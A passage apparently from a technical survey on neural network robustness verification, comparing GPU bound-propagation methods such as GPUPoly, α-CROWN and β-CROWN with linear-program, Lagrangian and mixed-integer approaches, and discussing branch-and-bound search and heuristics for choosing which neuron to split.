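Salman and colleagues measured how much solving the linear programs exactly can help. They solved one for every bound on every neuron and then for the margin, using a cluster with 1,000 CPU nodes. All their experiments together took more than 22 CPU-years. For an adversarially trained digit classifier with two layers of 100 units and ε = 0.05, a backward pass with fixed slopes left 33.1% of test images without a proof of robustness. Exact linear programs left 23.3%, and a mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit left 11.4%. For a network of the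 same shape trained to be certifiable, at ε = 0.1, the figures were 18.3%, 17.2% and 14.5%. Better slopes can close the gap between the backward pass and the exact linear programs. The gap between the linear programs and the mixed-integer solver remains because the triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately.

### Why the work suits a GPU

Almost all the arithmetic in a backward pass is multiplication of A by weight matrices. For a convolutional layer, this becomes a transposed convolution, which GPU libraries already provide for training. The subproblems in a branch-and-bound search all use the same weights and differ only in their neuron bounds and slopes, so a GPU can process many of them together in the same sequence of steps. Xu and colleagues bounded up to 400 subproblems at a time on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. The same algorithm was far slower on eight CPU cores.

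Memory is the main limit. When the pass bounds a whole layer, A has one row for each neuron in that layer and one column for each neuron in the layer the pass has reached. Two layers of 50,000 neurons give 2.5 billion coefficients, or 10 gigabytes in single precision, not counting the separate copy for upper bounds. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) reports that standard implementations ran out of memory on networks with about 170,000 neurons.

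The verifier GPUPoly is a version of DeepPoly that saves memory by exploiting the structure of convolutions. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the layer before it, so most of its row in A is zero. If its patch in one layer is w neurons wide, the patch in the preceding layer has width (w - 1)s + f, where f is the width of the filter and s is the stride, the distance the filter moves between neighbouring positions. For example, going backwards from a single neuron with stride 1, a filter of width 3 gives a patch of width 3, and then a filter of width 2 gives a patch of width 4. GPUPoly stores and multiplies only these patches. If the rows still do not fit in memory, it processes them in groups.

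GPUPoly tightens bounds progressively, as Tjeng and colleagues' verifier does. It starts with interval arithmetic and runs a backward pass only for neurons that are still unstable. During the pass, it regularly checks these neurons and drops any that it finds to be stable.

Skipping backward passes for all hidden neurons saves much more time but can make the bounds too loose to prove robustness. CROWN-IBP computes the hidden neurons' bounds with interval arithmetic and runs a backward pass only from the output. On three ordinarily trained networks, it needed at most 0.3 milliseconds per image but proved no images robust, while GPUPoly needed 8 to 266 milliseconds and proved 20,695 images robust.

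### Measured speed

GPUPoly's timings depend strongly on how the network was trained. The table gives median times per image, and its last column counts images proven robust among those that the network classified correctly. The CPU version of DeepPoly ran on a 14-core processor, and only on the smaller networks.

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | DeepPoly on CPU | GPUPoly | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
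| MNIST, fully connected | 3,010 | Ordinary | 8/255 | 8.3 s | 9.1 ms | 334 of 493 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,000 | Ordinary | 8/255 | 271 s | 266 ms | 428 of 495 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 3,010 | Ordinary | 1/500 | 15 s | 8.0 ms | 219 of 282 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 230,000 | Certified | 8/255 | 309 s | 4.5 ms | 138 of 232 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | Adversarial | 1/500 | – | 397 s | 648 of 823 |
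| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | Certified | 8/255 | – | 16.9 ms | 268 of 372 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 967,000 | Certified | 8/255 | – | 34.5 ms | 229 of 356 |

On the ordinarily trained networks, GPUPoly is about 900 to 1,900 times as fast as the CPU version by median runtime, although the paper's text claims only up to 250 times. On the convolutional network with certified training, it is 68,000 times as fast. Only part of that speedup can come from hardware, because the CPU version completes every backward pass, whereas GPUPoly can skip nearly all of them when most neurons are stable.

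Müller and colleagues lead with a time of 34.5 milliseconds for a network of almost a million neurons. That network classified only 356 of the 1,000 test images correctly. The two ResNet18 networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one took over 20,000 times as long as the other, even though it was tested with much smaller perturbations.

GPUPoly compares two versions of the same bound. Xu and colleagues compared bound propagation with a linear-program solver, but they timed complete searches rather than single bounds. They used three CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs, one CPU core, one GPU and a limit of one hour per problem. All the methods in the table use the same basic rule for choosing splits, and the times are averages in seconds.

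| Problems | Linear programs | Fixed slopes, batches | α-CROWN, one at a time | α-CROWN, batches | Lagrangian decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 | 16 |
| Base, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 362 | 42 | 52 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 | 3,013 | 1,384 | 634 | 628 |
| Wide | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 | 511 |
| Deep | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 | 230 |

With batches but fixed slopes, the search was slightly slower than with linear programs because the bounds were so loose. Tuning the slopes without batches made it 2 to 10 times as fast as the linear-program version, and doing both made it 5 to 44 times as fast. The true speedups are probably larger on the last three rows, because the linear-program version timed out on 35 to 54% of those problems and each timeout counted as one hour.

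Dividing the average time by the average number of subproblems gives an estimate of the time per bound. The linear-program version took 0.9 to 7.8 seconds per subproblem and batched α-CROWN took 5 to 57 milliseconds, so batched α-CROWN was about 140 to 1,000 times as fast. Both times include choosing splits. Xu and colleagues estimate that, without batching, α-CROWN computes a single bound 10 to 100 times as fast as the linear-program version.

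On the easy problems, α-CROWN needed an average of 2,589 subproblems, compared with 585 for linear programs. Ten gradient steps may not reach the best slopes, and a backward pass, unlike a linear program, cannot detect when a subproblem's splits contradict each other. Batching may also split subproblems that a more selective search would not. α-CROWN still finished far sooner because each subproblem took so little time.

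### Lagrangian decomposition

The last column of the table covers another GPU method from the same year. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) split the relaxed network into pieces that are easy to solve separately. Where two pieces meet, each gets its own copy of the shared variables, and a multiplier ρ penalises differences between the copies. For any ρ, the minima of the pieces add up to a valid lower bound, so the optimiser only has to search for a ρ that makes the bound tight.

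The two-neuron example needs one cut, between the linear layer and the ReLUs. By symmetry, both neurons can share one multiplier ρ ≥ 0. Each ReLU piece minimises -h + ρz over its triangle. Its minimum, at one of the corners, is the smallest of -2ρ, 0 and 2ρ - 2. The input piece minimises -ρ(z1 + z2) = -2ρ·x1 over the box, which gives -2ρ. The complete bound is

2.5 + 2·min(-2ρ, 0, 2ρ - 2) - 2ρ.

At ρ = 0 nothing links the pieces, and the result is the interval bound, -1.5. The bound rises to -1 at ρ = 1/4 and to -0.5 at ρ = 1/2, which is the best value and equals the minimum of the triangle linear program.

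In a real network, ρ has one entry for each shared variable. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes two ways to improve ρ: a gradient-type method and a proximal method, which limits how far each step moves from the last. Both use operations similar to forward and backward passes, so they also run well on GPUs. Bunel and colleagues proved that their bounds are at least as tight as those of earlier dual methods based on Lagrangian relaxation.

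In Xu and colleagues' tests, Lagrangian decomposition was about as fast as α-CROWN on the smallest network but took almost three times as long on the deepest. They attribute the difference to the decomposition's harder optimisation problem, which typically needs hundreds of iterations per subproblem. Lagrangian decomposition also starts from fixed neuron bounds, so the bounds it computes can't be tighter than those of the triangle linear program.

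A cut that keeps more information can get past this limit. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) describes the values entering each piece with a zonotope, the shape a box takes under a linear map. In the example, the possible pairs (z1, z2) form the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, whereas separate neuron bounds would allow the whole square around it. On the diamond, h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, and the margin is at least 0.5, the exact answer. In general, each piece is a two-layer network that is itself hard to verify, so Jordan and colleagues relax it too. They report tighter bounds in less time than linear programming and earlier Lagrangian methods.

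### First-order linear-program solvers

One could also keep the linear program and change the solver. PDLP and GPU versions of it such as cuPDLP use primal-dual hybrid gradient (PDHG), which alternates between a small step in the variables and a small step in the multipliers. Each step multiplies a vector by the constraint matrix or its transpose, which GPUs do efficiently. Unlike simplex solvers, PDHG never factorises a matrix. For the triangle relaxation of a network, the two products take about as much arithmetic as a forward and a backward pass.

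PDHG approaches the solution gradually, so an early result may slightly violate some constraints. This matters less for verification than for many other uses, because a verifier needs only the multipliers. All the variables in the program have known bounds, so any valid multipliers give a safe lower bound in closed form. α-CROWN has a simpler search because it needs one slope per unstable neuron and obtains the multipliers for the linear layers automatically, while PDHG has to find a multiplier for every constraint. PDHG also leaves the neuron bounds fixed.

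*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods in a solver that extends bound propagation from neural networks to general nonlinear optimisation over a box with additional constraints. It first uses bound propagation to replace the objective and every constraint with linear bounds, then adds the constraints to the objective with multipliers. For example, when minimising x on [0, 1] subject to x ≥ 1/2, bounding the objective alone gives 0. Adding the constraint with multiplier 1 gives x + (1/2 - x) = 1/2, the correct minimum.

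GEAR improves the multipliers with a fixed number of gradient steps, which may leave them far from their best values. It therefore also runs PDHG on the GPU for many boxes at once and keeps whichever multipliers give the higher bound. With a limit of 180 seconds, GEAR solved 421 of 505 benchmark problems, while Gurobi, the strongest of the six other solvers tested, solved 401. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that GEAR's bound on each box is looser than the one a full linear program gives, and that the approach suits highly nonlinear problems with few variables better than large structured ones. The tests did not include neural network verification, so they don't show whether PDHG would improve on α-CROWN there.

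## How does branch-and-bound run on a GPU?

GPU verifiers process subproblems from the search tree in batches, because processing one at a time would leave most of the chip idle. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tightened the bounds of Xu and colleagues' batched verifier and removed its dependence on a linear-programming solver.

### The batched search loop

The search keeps a list of open subproblems, which are the ones it has not yet proven. In outline, it runs as follows:

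```
bound the whole problem; if the bound is positive, return "holds"
open = [whole problem]
while open is not empty:
    if time or memory has run out, return "unknown"
    batch = up to n subproblems, removed from open
    for each subproblem in batch:
        choose an unstable neuron
        make two children, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0
    bound all the children in one GPU pass
    run the network on a promising input from each child
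    if any of these inputs has a margin of 0 or less:
        return "violated" and that input
    add every child whose bound is not positive to open
return "holds"
```

Each entry in the list needs only its splits, its neuron bounds and its lower bound. The batch size n depends on how much memory a backward pass takes. On a GPU with 24 GB of memory, Wang and colleagues used batches of 4,096 for some small CIFAR-10 networks but only 8 for a residual network. The first rounds cannot fill a large batch, because the number of open subproblems at most doubles each round. Reaching 1,024 subproblems takes at least ten rounds.

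Recomputing the bounds of every hidden neuron for each subproblem would take up most of the runtime. According to the appendix of *Beta-CROWN*, the verifier computes these bounds once, at the root, and then changes only the bounds of the neurons it splits. This loosens the bounds in each subproblem, but the verifier processes subproblems so much faster that verification still takes less time for most networks.

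The promising inputs take almost no extra work to find, because the backward pass ends with a linear lower bound on the margin, and the minimum of this bound is at a known corner of the input box. The verifier runs the network at that corner to compute the real margin. If the margin in the two-neuron example were 1.8 - h1 - h2, the first pass would give a bound of -1.2, with its minimum at x1 = 1. The real margin at that input is -0.2, which is negative, so the search would stop with a counterexample. Verifiers usually also run a gradient attack before the search begins.

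### The search tree of the two-neuron example

With the original margin, 2.5 - h1 - h2, the search needs five nodes. The table shows the linear expression that the backward pass produces at each node.

| Node | Splits | Lower bound on m | Minimum over the box | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 - x1 | -0.5 | split on z1 |
| 2 | z1 ≤ 0 | 1.5 - x1/2 + x2/2 | 0.5 | closed |
| 3 | z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5 - 3·x1/2 - x2/2 | -0.5 | split on z2 |
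| 4 | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 - x1 - x2 | 0.5 | closed |
| 5 | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 - 2·x1 | 0.5 | closed |

The first split improves the bound on only one side. At node 3 the first unit is exact, but the triangle relaxation of the second unit still allows h2 = 1 at the corner (1, 1), where z2 = 0 and the true output is 0. Splitting z2 removes that error, and all three leaves close at 0.5, the exact minimum.

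A GPU would bound nodes 2 and 3 in one pass and nodes 4 and 5 in another. With only two subproblems in each batch, this saves almost no time.

### How β-CROWN uses the splits

The last step of the backward pass minimises a linear expression over the whole input box, including inputs that the splits have excluded. Node 4 contains only inputs with x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 ≤ x2, but the calculation uses neither condition. This did not loosen the bounds in the example because every expression happened to reach its minimum at an input that satisfies the node's splits.

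It does matter for the earlier example y = 2·ReLU(z) - z, with z = x1 + x2. On the side z ≥ 0, the ReLU equals z, so y = z and the true minimum is 0. But the backward pass replaces z with x1 + x2 and minimises over the whole box. This gives -2 at (-1, -1), where z is negative. Before the split, a lower line with slope α = 1/2 gave the exact minimum, 0, so the split has made the bound worse.

β-CROWN fixes this with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that attaches a penalty to the split. Let L(x) be the linear lower bound on the margin. If z ≥ 0, then βz is never negative, so

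L(x) ≥ L(x) - βz.

The minimum of the right-hand side over inputs with z ≥ 0 is therefore a valid bound. Dropping the condition z ≥ 0 enlarges the set of inputs, which cannot raise the minimum, so the minimum over the whole box is also a valid bound. This bound is easy to compute again, but the penalty -βz now raises the value at inputs with negative z. For the side z ≤ 0, the term is +βz.

In the example, the expression becomes z - βz = (1 - β)z, and its minimum over the box is -2·|1 - β|. The minimum is -2 at β = 0, which is the ordinary backward pass, and 0 at β = 1.

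Only one step of the matrix recursion changes. Let s_k be a row vector with the entry -β for each neuron in layer k with the split z ≥ 0, +β for each with the split z ≤ 0, and 0 for the rest. Then

A_(k-1) = (A_k·D_k + s_k)·W_k,

and the constant c gains the extra term s_k·b_k. The new pass has the same order of running time as the old one. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune β by gradient steps, together with the slopes α, and stop at any point. Wang and colleagues took 20 steps per batch. They proved that with fixed neuron bounds, the best α and β give exactly the bound of the triangle linear program with the splits added as constraints.

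They also tested the effect of β by switching it off in their own code. The table gives the share of 200 test images that each version verified. The last column is the share on which a gradient attack failed, which no sound verifier can exceed.

| Network | α-CROWN, no branching | Branching without β | Branching with β | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 14.0% | 66.0% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
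| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 38.5% | 46.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 25.0% | 33.0% | 41.5% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 42.0% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

Branching accounts for most of the improvement on the first two networks, but on CNN-A-Mix the multipliers contribute as much as branching does. Linear programs that used α-CROWN's neuron bounds without branching verified the same percentages as α-CROWN. They took 40 to 977 seconds per image on these four networks, while α-CROWN took 1.6 to 5.5 seconds.

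Branching also did better than tightening the relaxation, which is another way to gain precision. Semidefinite programs can capture dependencies between neurons that linear programs miss, but they took two to three hours per property on a GPU. On the MNIST network they verified 43.4% of the images, while β-CROWN verified 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds. The semidefinite results came from an earlier publication, so the hardware may have differed, but that probably explains little of a gap this large.

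### Completeness and the remaining role of linear programs

Xu and colleagues gave a small example of a search that bound propagation alone cannot finish. The network computes ReLU(x) - ReLU(x) for x between -1 and 1, so its output is always 0 and the property "the output is at least 0" holds. Splitting both neurons gives four subproblems. In the one where the first neuron is off and the second is on, the output is -x, and the backward pass gives a lower bound of -1. No unstable neurons remain to split, so the search cannot go further.

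Xu and colleagues proved that a linear program can resolve every such case, but their verifier called a linear programming solver only when the number of open subproblems reached 12,000, the most that fitted in the GPU's memory. When the solver closed a subproblem, the verifier next tried its parent, since closing the parent also removes every subproblem below it.

β-CROWN can resolve these cases without a solver. In the subproblem above, the multiplier for the split x ≤ 0 turns -x into -x + βx, which is 0 at β = 1. If the splits contradict each other, the bound can rise without limit. Suppose one split requires x ≤ 0 and another x ≥ 0.2. Giving both the same multiplier adds

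βx - β(x - 0.2) = 0.2β

to the bound, which eventually becomes positive however low it was at first. The verifier then closes the empty subproblem like any other.

The completeness proof covers the worst case, in which the search has split every unstable neuron. No relaxed ReLUs or slopes are left, and the bound is a concave function of the multipliers, so gradient steps can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. With a line search to adjust the length of each step, the bound is guaranteed to converge to the exact minimum of the subproblem. The search ends because there are finitely many combinations of splits.

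This argument assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited time and memory. The published algorithm also stops when its upper and lower bounds on the minimum are within a small tolerance, so it may give no verdict if the true minimum is very close to zero. Most runs finish or time out long before they reach the worst case, in which every neuron has been split.

Conventional solvers remain useful for very small networks. For four fully connected digit classifiers, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget computing neuron bounds with Gurobi's mixed-integer solver on 16 CPU threads before starting the GPU search. The tighter bounds helped, but Wang and colleagues note that this method does not scale to larger networks.

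### Results against CPU verifiers

In each problem on the small CIFAR-10 networks Base, Wide and Deep, a verifier has one hour to determine whether a perturbation can make the network score one particular wrong class above the correct one. Xu and colleagues compared their GPU verifier with the linear-program version and with MIPplanet, a mixed-integer verifier that chooses its splits at random. On Deep, MIPplanet took an average of 2,843 seconds and timed out on 74% of the problems, while the GPU verifier averaged 82 seconds and timed out on 1.6%. The GPU verifier's advantage was much smaller on the hardest problems for Base, at 634 seconds against 2,172.

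Wang and colleagues used 100 problems per network and a newer card, an RTX 3090. The table gives average times in seconds, with the share of problems that timed out in brackets. Every method except MIPplanet and the one in the last row uses the same rule for choosing splits.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, CPU | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
| MIPplanet, CPU | 2,850 (68%) | 2,418 (46%) | 2,302 (40%) |
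| Lagrangian decomposition, GPU | 808 (20%) | 506 (10%) | 266 (4%) |
| Bound propagation without β, GPU | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| β-CROWN, GPU | 226 (6%) | 118 (3%) | 6.1 (0%) |
| β-CROWN, better choice of splits | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

By average time, the last version is 20 to 480 times as fast as the linear-program verifier and 24 to 400 times as fast as MIPplanet. Wang and colleagues claim a speedup of up to three orders of magnitude over verifiers based on linear programs. The averages understate the gap because many of the slower verifiers' runs stopped at the one-hour limit. But Wang and colleagues took the competing results from earlier publications, so some of the difference comes from hardware. The networks are also very small by current standards.

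### How much of the speed comes from the GPU?

Wang and colleagues ran the version of β-CROWN in the last row of the table above both with and without a GPU, which separates the GPU's effect from the algorithm's.

| Network | Hardware | Mean time | Mean subproblems | Subproblems per second | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 CPU core | 249 s | 7,886 | 32 | 4% |
| Base | 16 CPU cores | 223 s | 10,271 | 46 | 4% |
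| Base | GPU | 118 s | 208,018 | 1,759 | 3% |
| Wide | 1 CPU core | 178 s | 2,750 | 15 | 4% |
| Wide | GPU | 78 s | 116,913 | 1,493 | 2% |
| Deep | 1 CPU core | 47 s | 41 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Deep | GPU | 5.7 s | 41 | 7 | 0% |

(The rates are the mean number of subproblems divided by the mean time.)

Even on one CPU core, β-CROWN was about 10 to 60 times as fast as the linear-program verifier, so much of the speedup over older methods comes from bound propagation and the better choice of splits. Xu and colleagues also found that their verifier outperformed the linear-program version on a single CPU core.

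The GPU raised the rate on the Base network 56-fold but only halved the average time, partly because of timeouts. If each timeout counts as a full hour, three in 100 problems account for 108 seconds of the GPU's 118-second average. By the same calculation, the solved problems took an average of about 11 seconds on the GPU and 110 on one core. On the Deep network, the search needed so few subproblems that the GPU could not fill its batches.

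The 56-fold increase in rate let the verifier finish only one more of the 100 Base problems within the hour. The gain is small because the search tree grows exponentially with depth. If every path must be d splits long, the tree has 2^d leaves, so a machine s times as fast can search only log₂(s) levels deeper in the same time. That is fewer than six levels for a factor of 56 and about ten for a factor of 1,000. A network with thousands of unstable neurons can require far more levels.

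Faster hardware therefore helps most on problems the verifier could already nearly solve. For the others, the verifier has to shrink the search tree by choosing better neurons to split or tightening the bounds with cutting planes.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

The same loop works if each split halves the range of one input instead of fixing a neuron, so that each child is a smaller box. The last step of the backward pass minimises over that box exactly, so input splits need no multipliers. A smaller box also tightens the bounds of many neurons at once, although the verifier has to recompute them.

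In the two-neuron example, input splitting also takes five nodes if the search always halves the range of x1. The half [-1, 0] closes with a bound of 1.17, but [0, 1] has a bound of -0.17 and must be split again. Its two halves have bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, so both close.

The two methods differ more when the margin is smaller. If the margin is 2.1 - h1 - h2, its true minimum is 0.1. Splitting neurons still takes five nodes, because fixing a ReLU removes its error. Splitting x1 takes eleven nodes, because each halving reduces the error near x1 = 1 without removing it. The search has to continue until the last box is 1/16 wide.

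Whether it is better to split inputs or neurons usually depends on the number of inputs. Halving every input's range once produces 32 boxes for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, but 2^3072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Input splitting therefore suits controllers and other networks with few inputs, especially if they have many unstable neurons. Neuron splitting is better for image classifiers, where only some neurons are unstable and a few of those may account for most of the error.

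A search can also combine splits on neurons with splits on the ranges of variables. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies a neural controller together with the physical system it steers. It joins several time steps of the controller and the system into one graph and propagates linear bounds through it. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, can split a neuron in the controller or divide the range of a state variable, such as a position or speed, at any time step. Dividing a state variable's range tightens the linear bounds on the nonlinear equations of motion, whereas fixing a ReLU does not. Earlier verifiers encoded both the controller and the system as a mixed-integer program, which Akinwande and colleagues say does not scale to large networks.

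### Sigmoids, softmax and products

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended neuron splitting to functions that are not piecewise linear. Its method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB splits a neuron's range [l, u] at a point p into [l, p] and [p, u], and computes new linear upper and lower bounds on the function over each part. The multiplier works as before, except the penalty for the side z ≥ p is -β(z - p).

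A ReLU has only one sensible splitting point, 0, but a curved function has many, and the middle of the input range is often a poor choice. If the input of a sigmoid ranges from -2 to 10, the midpoint is 4, where the output is already 0.98. Splitting there leaves almost all of the bend between -2 and 4. GenBaB chooses the point that minimises the total area, over both sides of the split, between the lines that bound the function above and below.

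Finding this p for every neuron during the search would take too long. GenBaB instead computes p in advance for a fine grid of values of l and u, and stores the results in a table. During verification, it looks up the nearest pair. The table depends only on the types of function in the network, so it can be reused for any number of inputs.

Products need a further change because they have two inputs. They occur in LSTMs, a type of network for sequences, and in the attention layers of transformers. The standard relaxation of a product x·y on a rectangle uses two planes below the surface and two above. At any point, the higher of the two lower planes is below the true value by at most a quarter of the rectangle's area, so halving the range of either factor halves the largest error. Softmax consists of exponentials, a sum and a division, and the verifier can split the input ranges of the exponentials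 and the division in the same way.

One value may also feed several nonlinear functions. In an LSTM, the cell state enters both a product and a tanh, so splitting its range tightens two relaxations at once. GenBaB therefore splits the value rather than one of the functions, and it sums the areas for all the functions when it chooses the split point p.

The effect was largest for strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 sine units, Shi and colleagues raised the share of verified problems from 4% to 60%. But a sigmoid or sine never becomes exactly linear, however often the search divides its range. The completeness proof for ReLU networks therefore doesn't apply, and verifying a property that holds by only a small margin may require very many splits.

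### Beyond neural networks

GEAR, Zhou and colleagues' solver for nonlinear optimisation, uses the same batched loop with input splitting. The main difference is the threshold for closing a box. A verifier compares each bound with zero, whereas an optimiser compares it with the value of the best feasible solution found so far.

The difference matters a great deal in practice. Zhou and colleagues first ran the usual verification method, which combines input splitting, bound propagation and a gradient attack, on their 505 test problems. It solved none, because it kept no valid solutions to compare with the bounds. They then added the missing parts one group at a time:

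| Addition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Verification method alone | 0 |
| Simplification of the problem and other CPU routines | 219 |
| GPU search for solutions that satisfy the constraints | 269 |
| Bounds that use the constraints | 366 |
| Tighter relaxations of individual functions | 410 |
| Better choice of the variable to split | 421 |

Large-scale branching explains only part of GEAR's lead over Gurobi. GEAR solved 293 of its 421 problems without splitting the box. Half of the remaining 128 needed 318 or fewer boxes, though five needed at least 100,000.

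Starting the GPU and preparing the calculation also adds a few seconds. On problems that both GEAR and at least one CPU solver could finish, the fastest CPU solver typically needed less than a tenth of a second. GEAR overtook Gurobi in the number of problems solved only after 35 seconds. GEAR ran on an RTX 5090, and the other solvers ran on 16 CPU threads. GEAR solved no problem with more than 1,000 variables. On large structured problems such as water networks, the CPU solvers' proofs depend on cutting planes.

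## Which neuron should be split next?

The size of the search tree depends on which neuron the verifier splits at each node. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the ideal choice minimises the total time spent on bounding, and the number of subproblems often approximates that time well.

### The cost of a poor split

Suppose the two-neuron example had a third input x3 between -1 and 1, a third unit h3 = ReLU(x3), and the margin m = 2.5 - h1 - h2 - 0.01·h3. Splitting z1 and then z2 still proves the property in five nodes, because the relaxation of the third unit lowers each bound by at most 0.01. If the search splits the third unit first, it can't prove the property in either half without repeating the same five-node search, which brings the total to 11 nodes. Ten such useless splits at the top of every path would raise the total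 to 6,143. A poor split deep in the tree adds fewer nodes, since it duplicates only the small subtree below it.

A good split can also fix whether other neurons are on or off. In an example from *Learning to Split*, the pre-activations are 2·x1 and x1 - x2, where x1 lies between -1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and the output -h1 + h2 must stay above -0.5. If the first unit is off, x1 is at most 0, so the second unit is off too. The output is then 0, so that half is verified without further splits. Splitting the second unit first verifies neither half, because both contain counterexamples.

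### BaBSR's estimate

Strong branching, a method used in integer programming solvers, computes the actual bounds of both children for every possible split. With 500 unstable neurons, that means computing 1,000 bounds to choose one split. BaBSR, which Bunel and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead estimates the gain for every neuron from a single backward pass.

The pass gives each ReLU output h a coefficient A in the lower bound on the margin. BaBSR uses an early form of the pass, in which the upper and lower lines of an unstable neuron both have the slope s = u/(u - l). Let b be the constant in the neuron's weighted sum, and let g = -l·u/(u - l) be the largest gap between the triangle and the ReLU. Let p be the size of A if A is negative, and 0 otherwise. The neuron then contributes s·A·b - p·g to the bound. Fixing it as off changes this to 0, and fixing it as on changes it to A·b, so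 the estimated gains are

- p·g - s·A·b if the neuron is off,
- p·g + (1 - s)·A·b if it is on.

The score is the absolute value of the smaller gain, and BaBSR splits the neuron with the highest score. If b = 0, the score is p·g, the relaxation error multiplied by its weight in the bound. In the three-unit example, the first two neurons each score 1 and the third scores 0.005, so BaBSR avoids the useless split on the third.

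The estimate leaves out how a split changes the coefficients in earlier layers and the bounds of other neurons. Bunel and colleagues found that it worked poorly on networks whose units within a layer were highly correlated. Fixing one such unit noticeably changes the ranges of the others, which the score does not account for.

The estimate may also become less reliable deep in the tree. On a digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, BaBSR clearly beat a mixed-integer solver on easy properties but did slightly worse on the hardest. On a larger version of the classifier, where the time limit allowed far fewer splits, BaBSR beat the solver on easy and hard properties alike. Bunel and colleagues suggest that after many splits the rough estimates no longer reflect the real gains.

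Fukuda and colleagues adapted the same kind of score to splits on the difference between two copies of a neuron.

### Filtered smart branching

Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses the estimates to shortlist neurons, then computes real bounds for splitting each one. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* introduced it in 2021, along with a change to BaBSR's score meant to favour splits that improve both children. For each hidden layer, FSB shortlists the neuron with the highest revised score and the one with the highest p·g. It bounds both children of each candidate by fast bound propagation and chooses the candidate whose worse child has the highest bound.

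The CIFAR-10 network Deep has 6,756 ReLUs in five hidden layers. FSB therefore considers at most ten candidates and computes at most 20 quick bounds per decision, whereas strong branching could need 13,512.

The table compares four ways of choosing splits, all using the same Lagrangian method to bound subproblems and the same one-hour time limit. Each entry gives the average time and the average number of subproblems. The graph network is a learned method by Jingyue Lu and M. Pawan Kumar.

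| Rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 823 s, 146,700 | 524 s, 67,496 | 234 s, 15,443 |
| BaBSR with revised score | 704 s, 125,989 | 300 s, 38,477 | 256 s, 13,573 |
| Graph network | 634 s, 92,904 | 275 s, 25,337 | 88 s, 3,959 |
| FSB | 546 s, 85,434 | 247 s, 20,324 | 32 s, 1,702 |

On Deep, FSB needed about a ninth of BaBSR's subproblems and a seventh of its time. On Base, it needed 42% fewer subproblems and 34% less time. The average time per subproblem rose by 14 to 57%, but the paper reports that choosing splits took negligible time compared with bounding. Smaller trees fill the GPU's batches less fully, which may account for part of the increase.

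Used alone, the revised score reduced the number of subproblems on Deep but made the search slower, because it tended to split neurons in earlier layers. The verifier recomputed the bounds of all later layers after every split, so those splits required more computation.

α,β-CROWN uses a variant called k-FSB by default. As Akinwande and colleagues describe it, BaBSR proposes the k best candidates and the verifier chooses among them by their computed bounds. A small k makes the choices slightly worse but much faster.

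### Lookahead branching

FSB looks only one split ahead. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look further ahead near the top of the tree, where poor choices do the most damage. For each shortlisted neuron, their method

1. simulates both sides of the split and propagates bounds through each,
2. chooses another neuron on each side by a fast rule such as BaBSR, and splits that too,
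3. scores the four resulting subproblems, combines the scores, and restores the original state.

The verifier then splits the neuron with the best combined score. Each candidate requires six simulated subproblems, two at the first level and four at the second. In α,β-CROWN, Davis and colleagues used 15 candidates, or 90 simulated subproblems per decision, for the first five rounds and then switched to FSB. Five rounds contain at most 31 decisions, and therefore at most 2,790 simulated subproblems. That is a small share of a search with 100,000 subproblems, but it could exceed the entire search on an easy problem.

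Marabou, a CPU verifier descended from Reluplex, scores a split by how many other neurons it makes stable. If the split stabilizes *a* neurons on one side and *b* on the other, the score is *a*·*b*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Stabilizing 9 and 1 gives 9/11, or about 0.8, while stabilizing 5 and 5 gives 25/11, or about 2.3. Both splits stabilize ten neurons in total, but the first leaves one side almost as hard as before. A weakness of the formula is that a split scores zero if it stabilizes many neurons on one side and none on the other.

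The α,β-CROWN version scores each split using the neurons' ranges and their estimated influence on the margin. It applies the same balance formula to the scores of the two sides and adds half the result to the split's immediate score.

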